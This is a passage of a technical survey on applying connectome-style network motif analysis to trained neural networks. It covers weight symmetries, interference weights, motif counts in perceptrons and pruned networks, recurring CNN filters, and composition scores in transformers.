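effect = activation of source × (output direction of source · input direction of target)

The dot product in brackets comes from the weights and is always the same, while the activation changes with the input. If the dot product is 0.5, the effect is 2 when the source has an activation of 4, and zero when the source is inactive. The dot product alone gives one graph for the whole model, while the full expression gives a different graph for every prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses the full expression for its attribution graphs. The edges in these graphs also include effects that travel through attention heads, with each head's attention fixed at its values on that prompt. The graphs therefore show what information moved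 between positions in the text, but not why the heads moved it.

A graph built from a single prompt can also contain the same unit many times. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats one neuron at two positions in the text as two nodes. If three neurons form a feed-forward loop at each of five positions, the graph contains five loops. These loops all use the same weights, whereas five loops in a connectome would be five different sets of connections.

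The last kind of node comes from parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler components, only a few of which should be active on any one input.

Neurons and heads are parts of the network itself, whereas features come from a second model that researchers train to describe the first. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) warns that circuits made of learned features may partly reflect the chosen abstraction, and instead trains transformers with most of their weights at zero. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the prompt mentioned Zagreb, Croatia and Copenhagen, and features trained separately for each layer formed a path of length seven in which every feature stood for Copenhagen. When features could write to all later layers, features in the first layer replaced the whole path. The two graphs would give very different counts of chains,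 although the model and the prompt were the same.

### Density

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Any head can in principle affect any head in a later layer, which gives 66 × 144 = 9,504 connected pairs. There are 220 ways to choose three different layers and 12³ = 1,728 ways to choose one head from each, which gives 380,160 trios. Before any threshold is applied, every one of these trios is a feed-forward loop. They make up 78% of all possible trios of heads, as they would in an untrained model. A plain MLP has no feed-forward loops because each layer connects only to the next.

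Swapping connections gives no useful comparison for the full head graph. To swap the targets of A→B and C→D, neither A→D nor C→B may already exist. A→D is missing only if D's layer is no later than A's, and C→B is missing only if B's layer is no later than C's. But B's layer is later than A's, and D's is later than C's, so the two conditions cannot both hold. Since no swap is possible, every "random" version is identical to the original, and the Z-score is zero divided by zero.

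A threshold makes the graph sparser, but the layers still affect the counts. Within one pass through the network, signals travel only from earlier layers to later ones, so only four of the 13 three-node types can occur, and the cycle is not among them. If a threshold kept a random tenth of the head pairs, the graph would have about 380 feed-forward loops and no cycles. An Erdős–Rényi graph with the same number of nodes and connections would have about 287 feed-forward loops and 96 cycles. The feed-forward loop would appear about a third more often than expected, even though the connections were chosen at random. A null model for a trained network therefore has to keep the order of the layers, which connectome null models do not normally do.

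### Rescaling

Many networks use ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) states that ReLU(αx) = α ReLU(x) for any positive number α. This property complicates turning a network into a graph. Multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias (a constant added to its input) by 4 makes its activation four times as large. Dividing its output weights by 4 then cancels the change exactly.

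Take a neuron with an input weight of 0.5, a bias of −0.5 and an output weight of 2, in a graph that keeps weights of at least 1:

| Factor | Input weight | Bias | Output weight | Output when the input is 3 | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 2 | Output only |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | Input and output |
| 4 | 2 | −2 | 0.5 | 2 | Input only |

All three versions give the same output for every input, but each has a different graph. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) explain in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* that every ReLU neuron in a hidden layer has its own free scaling factor. A single threshold for a whole network therefore has no fixed meaning.

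Rescaling a ReLU neuron doesn't change the signs of its weights, because the factor has to be positive. But if the neurons use tanh, an S-shaped function, reversing the sign of all of a neuron's input weights, output weights and bias turns its excitatory connections into inhibitory ones and vice versa, without changing the network's output. Reversing one or more neurons in this way can turn any of the eight signed feed-forward loops into any of three others. The only property that stays the same is whether the direct and indirect routes from A to C have the same effect or opposite effects.

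Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change motif counts, because the counts ignore the nodes' names. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) reviews work in which researchers recovered everything about the weights of certain ReLU networks from the network's function, except the order and scaling of the neurons. In other networks, the weights can vary in more ways without changing the function. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) points out that if a neuron is never active, its output weights can take any value, so a dead neuron could have many strong edges. Two identical neurons can also share their output weights in any proportion. With a threshold of 1, weights of 1.2 and 0 give one edge, while weights of 0.6 and 0.6 give none.

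One remedy is to divide out the scale, as Wang's coupling coefficient does. Multiplying all of a head's weights by a constant does not change the coefficient, which measures how well the writing and reading directions match but not how strong the signal is. In graphs of single prompts, the scale of the source already cancels, because rescaling a feature to have four times the activation makes its output weights a quarter of the size. The scale of the target does not cancel, but dividing the edges entering each node by their total removes it, as Ameisen and colleagues do when they trace influence through a graph.

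### Rotation

The residual stream is a list of numbers. If each number is a node, rotating the stream can change the graph's motifs without changing the computation. Suppose the stream has only two coordinates. One component writes (1, 0) to it and a later component reads along (1, 0), so the link between them has strength 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and the graph is a chain through the first coordinate. If both vectors are rotated by 45 degrees, to about (0.71, 0.71), each coordinate contributes about 0.5 and the link still has strength 1. But the graph now has two routes from the first component to the second. These routes form a bi-parallel, one of the worm's motifs.

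Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied a random rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to a trained transformer's residual stream. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, was about 3.02 nats, and the rotation changed it by much less than retraining from a different random start would. *ARO* (2026) adds that the token embeddings, every layer and the final output step must all use the same rotation.

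Some transformers also subtract the average of the coordinates at each layer, which makes one direction special. Elhage and colleagues used a version without this step. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to move the subtraction into the neighbouring weights of an existing model. The model can then be rotated freely.

The coordinates of a trained model are not fully interchangeable in practice. In a model with 1,280 coordinates, Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 in a typical layer sometimes took extreme values. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a training algorithm that adjusts its steps separately for each coordinate. Models they trained with a different random rotation at every read and write performed just as well, so the network does not need these special coordinates. A motif made of such coordinates could reflect the training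 algorithm more than the network's computation.

MLP neurons do not have this problem, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would change the result. In Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons, measured before the MLP writes to the stream, were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the coordinates of the MLP's output. They think the neuron circuits are smaller because neurons avoid the rotation problem.

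A graph of heads or features is also unchanged by rotation if its edges are dot products or matrix products, since these stay the same when both sides rotate together. The individual numbers inside a head are less meaningful. Zhao and colleagues show that a head's query and key matrices, which determine which positions it attends to, can both change without any effect as long as their product doesn't.

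### Superposition and interference weights

Superposition can give the weight between two neurons more than one meaning, but how much this matters depends on the purpose of the graph. On a test of subject–verb agreement, Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly, which is close to the number of learned features required. Ameisen and colleagues found that features did substantially better than neurons when they also measured how interpretable the nodes were. Both results can hold because a small set of neurons can control a behaviour even if each neuron also does other things.

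Using features as nodes moves the problem to the edges, because the graph then includes some that the computation does not need. If a network stores three features in two dimensions, the most even arrangement puts their directions 120 degrees apart, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. A later component that reads the first feature then also picks up −0.5 times each of the other two, so the graph has edges from those features to the component as well.

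Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such edges interference weights. They trained a small network to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and restore them. Ideally, each feature would connect only to its own output, which would give 100 edges. The other 9,900 weights cannot all be zero, because 100 directions cannot all be at right angles to each other in 20 dimensions. If every feature has a weight of 1 to its own output, the root-mean-square size of the other weights must be at least 0.2.

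A threshold can remove interference weights if they are all small. But in a second toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated task, they overlapped in size with the useful weights. Olah and colleagues chose the settings to produce this overlap, which they had seen signs of in a real language model. They describe the results as preliminary.

Stronger evidence comes from a trained transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) rewrote it as a graph of tokens, positions, features and outputs with about 331 million virtual weights. To complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, the prediction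 gets worse. Other paths usually outweigh it, so its effect on the output is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective weights from "IN".

Some large weights were informative. For example, a feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to the pieces of Chinese characters it helps predict. But overall, useful and harmful weights occurred at every size. A connection with many synapses is probably real, but a large virtual weight is not necessarily useful.

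Turner and colleagues got better results by ranking the weights by their estimated effect on the output. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. The remaining 15% is about 50 million edges. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights reduced the loss on average, and the top 2.4% or so accounted for 90% of the total benefit in the sample. But even 2.4% of the graph is about 8 million edges, more than the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues think that a different set of nodes might give a sparser graph.

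Ameisen and colleagues reduce interference by multiplying each virtual weight by the source feature's average activation when the target is active, counting cases more heavily when the target is strongly active. A virtual weight of 2 becomes zero if the two features are never active together, and a weight of 0.1 becomes 0.8 if the source's average is 8. This made the strongest connections of one feature much easier to interpret, but the graph then depends on both the model's weights and the text used to calculate the averages. Golimblevskaia and colleagues instead keep only unusually large weights, then run the model to check that the tokens these weights point to really activate the feature. This works for features that respond to particular tokens, but not for those that depend on context.

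Whether to remove interference weights also depends on the question. They should be removed when searching for useful parts, but not when counting every connection. Olah and colleagues note that these weights are real connections and may help explain adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a network to make mistakes.

### Advantages over a connectome

Researchers can read every weight, activation and gradient (the effect of a small change) in a trained network. Unlike a brain wiring diagram, it has no split neurons, missed synapses or connections of unknown sign. This is fully true only of the network's own parts, because learned features introduce errors of their own. In an 18-layer language model, Ameisen and colleagues' largest feature set, with 10 million features, left about 11.5% of the MLP outputs unexplained, by their normalised measure. When these features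 replaced the MLPs, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts.

Activity records for a trained network are also complete, whereas the MICrONS researchers recorded fewer than half of the cells in their sample. Turner and colleagues estimated the effect of every virtual weight over about 537 million tokens of text.

Researchers can also switch off any part of a trained network, measure the result, restore the part and repeat the experiment on an identical copy. Edges between features are harder to test. Turner and colleagues could remove a single virtual weight from their expanded model, but they could not make the same change in the original model because each of its parameters contributes to many virtual weights.

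Retraining the network is another way to separate useful structure from accidents. Olah and colleagues trained two copies of their first toy network from different random starts, and the useful weights agreed between the copies while the interference weights did not. The nearest equivalent in neuroscience is to compare several animals, each of which needs its own reconstruction. Researchers know which features correspond in the toy network because they chose the inputs and outputs, but in a language model they first have to match the features of one copy to those of the other.

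### Which connectome assumptions survive

A motif search in a brain takes several things for granted, and each choice of nodes preserves a different set of them:

| Nodes | Are they parts of the network itself? | Does each tend to have one meaning? | Are most possible edges absent? | Does one graph cover all inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | Yes | Often not | No | Yes |
| Attention heads | Yes | Often not | No | Yes |
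| Features, across all inputs | No | More often | No | Yes |
| Features active on one prompt | No | More often | Only after pruning | No |
| Components of the weights | No | This is the aim | No | Only for the weights |

Pruned graphs of a model's computation on a single prompt come closest to the sparsity of a connectome. Ameisen and colleagues report that these graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A graph with 500 nodes and 20,000 edges would contain 8% of the possible directed connections, compared with 3.6% in the hermaphrodite worm. But pruning keeps the nodes and edges that most affect one output, so the graph is a biased sample of the model's connections.

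Swapping connections also assumes that each connection could change while the others stayed the same. Virtual weights do not meet this condition. Turner and colleagues' model has more than 100 virtual weights for every parameter, so changing one parameter changes many edges at once. A swapped graph might therefore be impossible to produce with any setting of the parameters.

Directions in the residual stream can also create patterns, much as physical distance can in a brain. Suppose A and B write to the stream, C and D read from it, and an edge's strength is the cosine of the angle between the writing and reading directions. If the edges from A to C, A to D and B to C all have a strength of 0.95, each angle is about 18 degrees. The angle between B and D is then at most about 55 degrees, so the edge from B to D has a strength of at least about 0.58. With a threshold of 0.5, the first three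 edges therefore guarantee the fourth, which completes a bi-fan. A search that ignored these angles could report the bi-fan as a motif.

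## Recurring weight patterns in small and image networks

A plain perceptron is the easiest trained network to treat like a connectome because it has no residual stream and its neurons cannot be rotated into one another. Two research groups have discarded the smaller weights of such networks and counted small patterns among those that remained. In image networks, researchers have mostly looked instead for recurring patterns in the grids of numbers that make up individual connections.

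### Motif counts in a small perceptron

Zambra, Maritan and Testolin (2020), in *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a perceptron with 31 inputs, hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons, and four outputs. They also tried two versions with larger hidden layers. The network had to sort artificial data into four classes. To see whether the data would leave a mark on the wiring, they made two datasets:

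- In the binary-tree data, the 31 values form a hierarchy, like a series of questions about a living thing (does it move, and if so, does it swim?).
- In the clusters data, the values form four separate groups. Each class gives one group a fixed set of values and leaves all the others at −1.

The experiments combined each dataset with three ways of choosing the random starting weights. The "normal" method draws every weight from the same narrow bell curve, the "orthogonal" method uses orthogonal matrices, and the "Xavier" method adjusts the width of the bell curve to the size of each layer. Every network reached 100% accuracy on its training data.

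In an earlier version of the paper, Zambra, Testolin and Maritan (2019) explain that they then made the graph sparse by fitting a bell curve to all the weights together and dropping every weight at which the curve was at least 55% of its maximum height. This removes weights within about 1.1 standard deviations of the centre, which is roughly 73% of all the weights if the curve fits well. They labelled the remaining weights as strongly positive, strongly negative or mild, and searched the labelled graph with FANMOD, a motif program by the inventor of ESU.

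Two four-node patterns, which Zambra and colleagues call the diamond and the bi-parallel, stood out with both datasets and all three initialization methods. Other researchers use both names for a single pattern, in which one node reaches another through two intermediates, so one of these two patterns is probably the bi-fan. Zambra and colleagues note that the same patterns are common in cells' signalling networks, where proteins activate one another in successive layers, and suggest that cells and perceptrons may process information in similar ways.

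The layers alone could explain much of this result. Connections in a perceptron run only from one layer to the next, so only ten of the 199 four-node types can occur. Eight of these have three connections, and the other two, the bi-fan and the diamond, have four. Keeping a random quarter of the weights in an untrained 31-20-10-4 network gives a graph with about 380 bi-fans and 244 diamonds on average. Random graphs that keep every neuron's degrees but let connections join any two layers would have only about 170 bi-fans and 55 diamonds, so both patterns would look like motifs even without training.

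The scores fit this explanation, because the diamond and the bi-parallel already stood out most before training, when the weights were still random. Training changed the scores much more with the normal method than with the other two. Zambra and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out effects of the architecture or the starting weights. They propose testing this by starting from a network in which these patterns are rare and seeing whether training makes them common.

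The starting weights can also affect which connections the cut-off keeps in the graph. The Xavier method gives each layer's weights a variance proportional to 1/(inputs + outputs), which is 1/51 for the first layer and 1/14 for the last. The last layer's weights therefore start with almost twice the standard deviation of the first layer's, so a single cut-off keeps a larger share of them.

Networks initialized with orthogonal or Xavier weights learned faster, and Zambra and colleagues suggest that having useful motifs from the start may have helped. But these networks also started with larger weights, which alone could speed up learning. The most common five-node patterns differed between the two datasets, but Zambra and colleagues could not tell whether the data or random variation in training caused this. A larger network trained on handwritten digits had the same motifs as the small ones,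 which is consistent with the layered structure producing them.

### Motif counts in 350 pruned networks

Zahn, Daniel and Kutz (2025), in *Motif distribution and function of sparse deep neural networks*, used larger networks and a null model that keeps the layers. Each network learned to control a simulated hawkmoth by predicting the force and torque that would take it from a given starting state to an intended final position. The networks had ten inputs, hidden layers of 400, 400, 400 and 16 neurons, and seven outputs, for a total of 330,512 weights each.

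Zahn and colleagues trained 350 of these networks from different random starting weights. They then removed the smallest weights in stages, retraining the networks after each stage, until only 2% of each network's weights, or about 6,600, were left. They counted how often each of eight patterns appeared in each network and in 1,000 random networks with the same number of neurons and connections in every layer.

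At 98% sparsity, the average score for every pattern was roughly 10 standard deviations or more from the random mean. Chains of two and three connections were rarer than in the random networks, and the other six patterns were more common. In lightly pruned networks, most scores were close to zero because there are few ways to rearrange a nearly full layer. The profiles were similar across all 350 networks, and Zahn and colleagues conclude that such networks converge on a characteristic set of motifs. They suggest that the motifs may encode what the network does, but leave that to future experiments.

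### How much the degrees explain

This null model is a layered version of the Erdős–Rényi model, so hubs can still make a pattern appear more often than expected. For most of the eight patterns, hubs are the only possible cause. In the table, k_in and k_out are a neuron's in-degree and out-degree, and C(n, 2) = n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs among n items.

| Pattern | How to count it | Do the degrees determine the count? |
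|---|---|---|
| Two neurons converging on one | Add up C(k_in, 2) over all neurons | Yes |
| Three neurons converging on one | Add up C(k_in, 3) over all neurons | Yes |
| One neuron diverging to two | Add up C(k_out, 2) over all neurons | Yes |
| One neuron diverging to three | Add up C(k_out, 3) over all neurons | Yes |
| Chain of two connections | Add up k_in × k_out over all neurons | Yes |
| Chain of three connections | For each connection, multiply the source's k_in by the target's k_out, then add up | No |
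| Bi-fan | Add up C(shared targets, 2) over all pairs of neurons in a layer | No |
| Bi-parallel | Add up C(two-step routes, 2) over all pairs of neurons two layers apart | No |

Researchers can preserve both the layers and the degrees by swapping the targets of two connections that lie between the same two layers. The first five counts stay the same however many swaps they make, so the standard deviation of each count is zero and these patterns have no Z-score.

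A high Z-score can come from degrees alone. For example, a network might have four inputs, four outputs and eight of the 16 possible connections between them. If two of the outputs receive four connections each, there are 6 + 6 = 12 converging pairs. If every output receives two connections, there are only four. Placing the eight connections at random gives an average of 5.6 pairs with a standard deviation of 1.17, so the first arrangement has a Z-score of about 5.5. But every graph with the same degrees also has 12 pairs, so the score is high only because two outputs receive all the connections.

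A bi-fan count can add information beyond the degrees. Suppose every input and every output in the same example has exactly two connections. The connections can form either two separate bi-fans or a single ring of eight connections with no bi-fan. Of the 90 possible layouts with these degrees, 18 have two bi-fans, so the average is 0.4 bi-fans per layout. A trained layer with two bi-fans would differ from most of these layouts in a way that its degrees could not explain.

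Hubs still increase the expected number of bi-fans, and pruning may well create hubs, because a neuron with only small weights can lose all its connections. For example, two neighbouring layers of 400 neurons that keep 3,200 of their 160,000 connections have about 12,800 converging pairs and 1,000 bi-fans if the connections are placed at random. If only 100 neurons in the second layer receive connections, 32 each, there are 49,600 converging pairs and about 15,000 bi-fans, even if the sources are still chosen at random. The high bi-fan and bi-parallel scores of the moth networks could therefore have the same cause as their high converging scores. Measuring how much of the bi-fan and bi-parallel scores this leaves unexplained would require a comparison with random networks that preserve each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections.

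The shortage of two-connection chains also means simply that neurons with many inputs tended to have few outputs. If one neuron has three inputs and one output, and another has one input and three outputs, they form 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6 chains. If the first instead has three of each and the second has one of each, they form 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. This is a real property of the pruned networks and might be worth studying, but it concerns individual neurons more than groups of them.

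Two of the published counts also appear to conflict with the formulas. For one network at 98% sparsity, Zahn and colleagues report 64,249 cases of two neurons converging on one and 64,182 cases of three neurons converging on one. Only 1,223 neurons in the network can receive connections, so 64,249 converging pairs would have to produce at least about 188,000 converging trios. A program would produce the published figures if it counted pairs instead of trios at neurons with three or more inputs, and if 67 neurons had exactly two inputs. Such a counting error could also explain why the two patterns had such similar scores, which Zahn and colleagues attribute to the similarity of the patterns.

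The agreement among the 350 networks suggests that training and pruning have consistent effects. It does not show that the task determines the motifs, because all the networks had the same architecture, data and pruning schedule. Comparing them with networks trained on another task would help test this. Zahn and colleagues also suggest pruning weights at random instead of by size, which would help show how much of the profile comes from the pruning rule.

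### Motifs in a network's design

Some recent studies look for motifs in a network's design, which is set before training, instead of in its trained weights. *GraDE* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searches collections of network architectures for frequent subgraphs. A node is typically an operation, such as a convolution, and the edges show how data pass between operations. The method trains a generative model on a sample of subgraphs, then uses the probability the model assigns to a new subgraph to estimate how common that subgraph is. For large patterns, it found subgraphs with a median frequency up to 30 times that of the patterns found by sampling alone. It ranks patterns by frequency, without comparing them with those in random graphs.

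Researchers can also build motifs into a network. *Functional building blocks of neural networks*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, describes recurrent networks (whose connections can form loops) built with different mixtures of 13 motifs. Some motifs made the networks more robust, and others made them more flexible. This is evidence that small patterns can affect how a network behaves, but not that training produces them.

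*Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) tests whether wiring predicts performance, using networks small enough to count every three-node pattern. A separate perceptron learns to predict performance from structural features of half the networks and is tested on the other half. In a design like this, performance could be attributed to motifs only if motif counts predicted it better than node degrees do.

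### Patterns found by hand in InceptionV1

The image networks in this section are convolutional. Each layer has several channels, each of which applies the same detector at every position in the image. As *Visualizing Weights* explains, the connection between two channels is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. These weights can form a spatial pattern. For example, positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right make the receiving channel respond to a vertical edge in the channel below.

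Olah and colleagues found motifs in InceptionV1 by examining these weight grids alongside pictures of what each channel responds to. One motif is equivariance, where transforming the input, for example by rotating it, produces a corresponding change in which detectors respond. InceptionV1 has a family of curve detectors, each for a different orientation. A curve detector in one layer is excited by earlier detectors for similar orientations and inhibited by those for opposite orientations. The weight grids rotate along with the orientation, so a researcher who understands one detector in the family can predict most of the wiring of the others.

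Equivariance involves both a repeated arrangement of connections and a repeated shape within them. Unioning over cases, the motif in the dog-head circuit, depends more on what the channels represent. Its wiring consists of two pathways that inhibit each other and then converge. A search for this wiring would also find pathways that represent unrelated things, and could not distinguish them from real unions of two cases.

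High-low frequency detectors, which respond where fine detail meets coarse detail, are another family of this kind. *Visualizing Weights* describes how the weights into six of them reduce largely to two groups of earlier neurons, one for fine detail and one for coarse. The six detectors combine these groups in different spatial patterns.

A repeated shape can also come from the architecture. In networks that average over the whole image after their last convolutional layer, the weights in the last few layers form horizontal bands, which *Visualizing Weights* calls weight banding. The bands recur across many neurons, so a program that looked only for repeated shapes would find them easily, but they need not correspond to any particular feature.

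Hand-picked examples cannot show how much of InceptionV1 the motifs cover. Equivariance would be fairly easy to measure. A program could rotate each grid and check whether it matches the corresponding grid in the next orientation better than it matches grids from randomly chosen channels.

### Sorting filters automatically

Automatic sorting works best on depthwise-separable networks, which split a convolution into two steps. In an ordinary convolution, each pair of input and output channels has its own grid of weights, called a filter. With 100 input channels, 100 output channels and 7×7 filters, that is 10,000 filters and 490,000 weights. A depthwise-separable layer gives each input channel a single filter, then mixes the channels using one weight per input-output pair. This takes 100 filters and 4,900 + 10,000 = 14,900 weights.

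In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) collected more than a million depthwise filters in each of two sizes from trained image networks. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to reduce each filter to a single number between 0 and 1. Gradually increasing this number from 0 to 1 produced a continuous range of filter shapes, and they labelled ten sections of this range by eye. The shapes included a positive centre with a negative surround, the reverse, edge detectors in several directions, and crosses. They counted a 7×7 filter as classified if its cosine similarity to one of 10,000 reconstructed shapes was at least 0.7.

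| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet | Filters classified |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2 tiny | 83.0% | 97.33% |
| ConvNeXtV2 large | 84.3% | 90.82% |
| ConvNeXtV2 huge | 86.3% | 82.08% |
| ConvNeXt tiny | 82.1% | 95.21% |
| HorNet tiny | 82.8% | 80.71% |
| ConvMixer | 80.1% | 56.64% |

ImageNet is a standard set of labelled photographs. Filters of pure noise could not produce these percentages by chance, because at most about one random 7×7 filter in 9,000 would be close enough to match any of the 10,000 shapes. Smooth random filters would match more often, so a stricter null model would use random filters as smooth as the trained ones. Babaiee and colleagues also inspected ordinary convolution filters from older networks and found no comparable patterns.

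They also suggest that more accurate models have more filters of these types. The weak result for ConvMixer fits this, but across the three ConvNeXtV2 models in the table, the share of classified filters falls from 97% to 82% as accuracy rises from 83.0% to 86.3%.

The mixture of shapes depends on the layer and the architecture. In a ConvNeXtV2 model, centre-surround filters dominate the early layers, and crosses make up almost all the recognisable filters in the last layer. Most networks with 5×5 filters also have some filters that contain a solid square, always in the same corner within a given network. Babaiee and colleagues think this happens because a larger square doesn't fit neatly in the middle of a 5×5 grid.

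### Replacing thousands of filters with eight

Sorting shows that filters look alike, but not that one can replace another. Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*. They started with 50 shapes from an autoencoder and removed them one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal reduced accuracy least. A second search among close variants of the best ten left them with eight. They then replaced every filter in a trained network with its best fit of the form a × f + b, where f is one of the eight filters and a and b are numbers, without retraining the network.

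| Model | Original filters | Original accuracy | With the eight chosen filters | With eight random filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2 tiny | 6,624 | 83.0% | 76.7% | 0.10% |
| ConvNeXtV2 huge | 49,632 | 86.3% | 82.8% | 0.09% |
| HorNet tiny | 11,488 | 82.3% | 76.0% | 0.96% |

Random guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1% accuracy. The HorNet result is especially useful because Babaiee and colleagues chose the eight filters by their effect on ConvNeXtV2 tiny, a different architecture. The same eight shapes can evidently perform much of the function of thousands of filters in networks they were not selected for.

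The eight filters also worked in networks trained from scratch. Babaiee and colleagues fixed the filters at the start and trained everything else, including a constant added to each filter. ConvNeXtV2 tiny then reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 82.5% for normal training. On a small set of pet photographs, a smaller ConvNeXt model improved from 36.3% to 66.4%. These results show that a network does not need thousands of different filters. However, the trainable layers might compensate for other fixed filters as well, which could be tested by training the same network with eight arbitrary fixed filters.

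The filters resemble shapes that image-processing researchers derived mathematically long before these networks existed. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) models them with Gaussian functions and their derivatives, which blur an image or measure how quickly its brightness changes. Replacing the learned filters with these idealised ones gave almost equally good results. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues argue that such filters remain general even in deep layers, where researchers had expected them to specialise in particular classes. The filters may recur because each one works on a single channel, and blurring or finding edges is useful for almost any image.

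### Shared templates and shared subgraphs

A filter that recurs in this way is a weight template, a set of numbers that appears in many places. Recurring templates and recurring subgraphs can each occur without the other. Suppose two networks both have one channel that detects horizontal edges and one that detects vertical edges. In the first network, the mixing layer combines the two channels to detect corners. In the second, it sends them to separate, unconnected channels. Sorting the filters gives the same result for both networks, but their graphs are different. Conversely, a motif search counts two feed-forward loops as the same type even if one consists of edge detectors and the other of blurring filters.

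Depthwise filters are more like the cell types of a connectome than its motifs. Each filter belongs to one channel, so sorting the filters labels the nodes but doesn't show how they connect. Unlike the fly's cell types, these labels are based only on the filters' shapes, not on each channel's partners. Identical filters may also receive inputs with different meanings. An edge detector in an early layer might find edges in brightness, while the same filter in a later layer finds the boundary of a region that looks like fur.

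The 49,632 filters of ConvNeXtV2 huge also contain only about 2.4 million of the model's 660 million weights. Most of the rest are in the layers that mix channels, which the substitution experiment left unchanged. The experiment could therefore have succeeded even if the mixing pattern never repeats.

Researchers could combine the two approaches by labelling each channel with its filter type and searching the mixing weights for subgraphs. With eight labels, a feed-forward loop would have 8³ = 512 versions, many probably too rare to test. The mixing layers are dense, so the search would also need a weight threshold and a null model that preserves the layers, the degrees and the number of connections between each pair of filter types.

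## Wiring maps of whole language models

A language model's weights lack the spatial layout of an image filter, so researchers look for structure in how its components connect. They measure how closely the output of one component matches what a later component reads from the residual stream. Measuring every such pair gives a graph of the whole model, the closest equivalent of a connectome for a transformer.

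### Measuring one connection

Wang measures the connection between a writer and a reader with the coupling coefficient:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

The matrix W determines what the writer adds to the residual stream, and the matrix R determines what the reader takes from it. The bars stand for the size of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The product RW is the part of the writer's output that the reader picks up. For two attention heads, C is the composition score that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2021.

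An MLP neuron reads along one direction and writes along another. For two neurons, C is therefore the cosine of the angle between the first neuron's writing direction and the second's reading direction, ignoring its sign. A head uses many directions (up to 64 in GPT-2 small), and C² is a weighted average over all of them:

C² = Σ pₖ qₗ cos²θₖₗ

Here pₖ is the share of the reader's squared weight on its k-th direction, qₗ is the share of the writer's on its l-th, and θₖₗ is the angle between those two directions. Suppose a reader has 80% of its squared weight on direction a and 20% on b, while a writer has 90% on a and 10% on c. If a, b and c are at right angles, the reader and writer overlap only on a, so C² = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and C is about 0.85.

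The same formula gives the chance level. In a stream with d dimensions, the squared cosines between any direction and the d axes add up to 1, so the squared cosine between a random direction and a fixed one averages 1/d. C² is a weighted average of such squared cosines, so E[C²] = 1/d. In GPT-2 small, d is 768, so the chance level for C is about 0.036.

C is higher when the match between two heads is concentrated on a few directions. If two heads use exactly the same 64 directions with equal weight on each, C² is 64 × (1/64)² = 1/64. If they share one direction that carries almost all their weight, C² is close to 1. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, consider this a flaw. Their measure ignores these weights and adds up the overlap between the two sets of directions. The first pair of heads would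 get the maximum score of 64, and the second could score as little as 1.

The two measures rank the head pairs of GPT-2 small similarly overall, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.89, but among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Selecting pairs that score high on either measure lowers the correlation by itself, but Yamagiwa and colleagues also found that many of the pairs with the highest composition scores had little overlap by their own measure. A graph that keeps only the strongest connections, and any motifs in it, therefore depend on the researcher's choice of measure.

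### The induction circuit

To decide where to attend, a head compares a query from the current position with keys from that position and earlier ones. It then copies values from the positions that match. An earlier head can affect any of the three:

| Type of connection | What the earlier head affects | R in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| K-composition | The keys, which determine what a position matches | Query-key matrix |
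| Q-composition | The query, which determines what the later head attends to | Query-key matrix, transposed |
| V-composition | The values, which the later head copies | Output-value matrix |

In all three cases, W is the earlier head's output-value matrix. The earlier head could also affect the query and the keys at once, but Wang proves that this effect, measured the same way, cannot be stronger than either K-composition or Q-composition alone.

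The best-known pattern that researchers have found with these scores is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later reaches "Ada" again:

1. At the position of "Lovelace", a previous-token head copies information about the preceding word, "Ada", into the residual stream.
2. At the second "Ada", an induction head produces a query that matches positions preceded by "Ada". The information from step 1 is now part of the key at "Lovelace", so the head attends there.
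3. The induction head copies "Lovelace", which makes it more likely as the next word.

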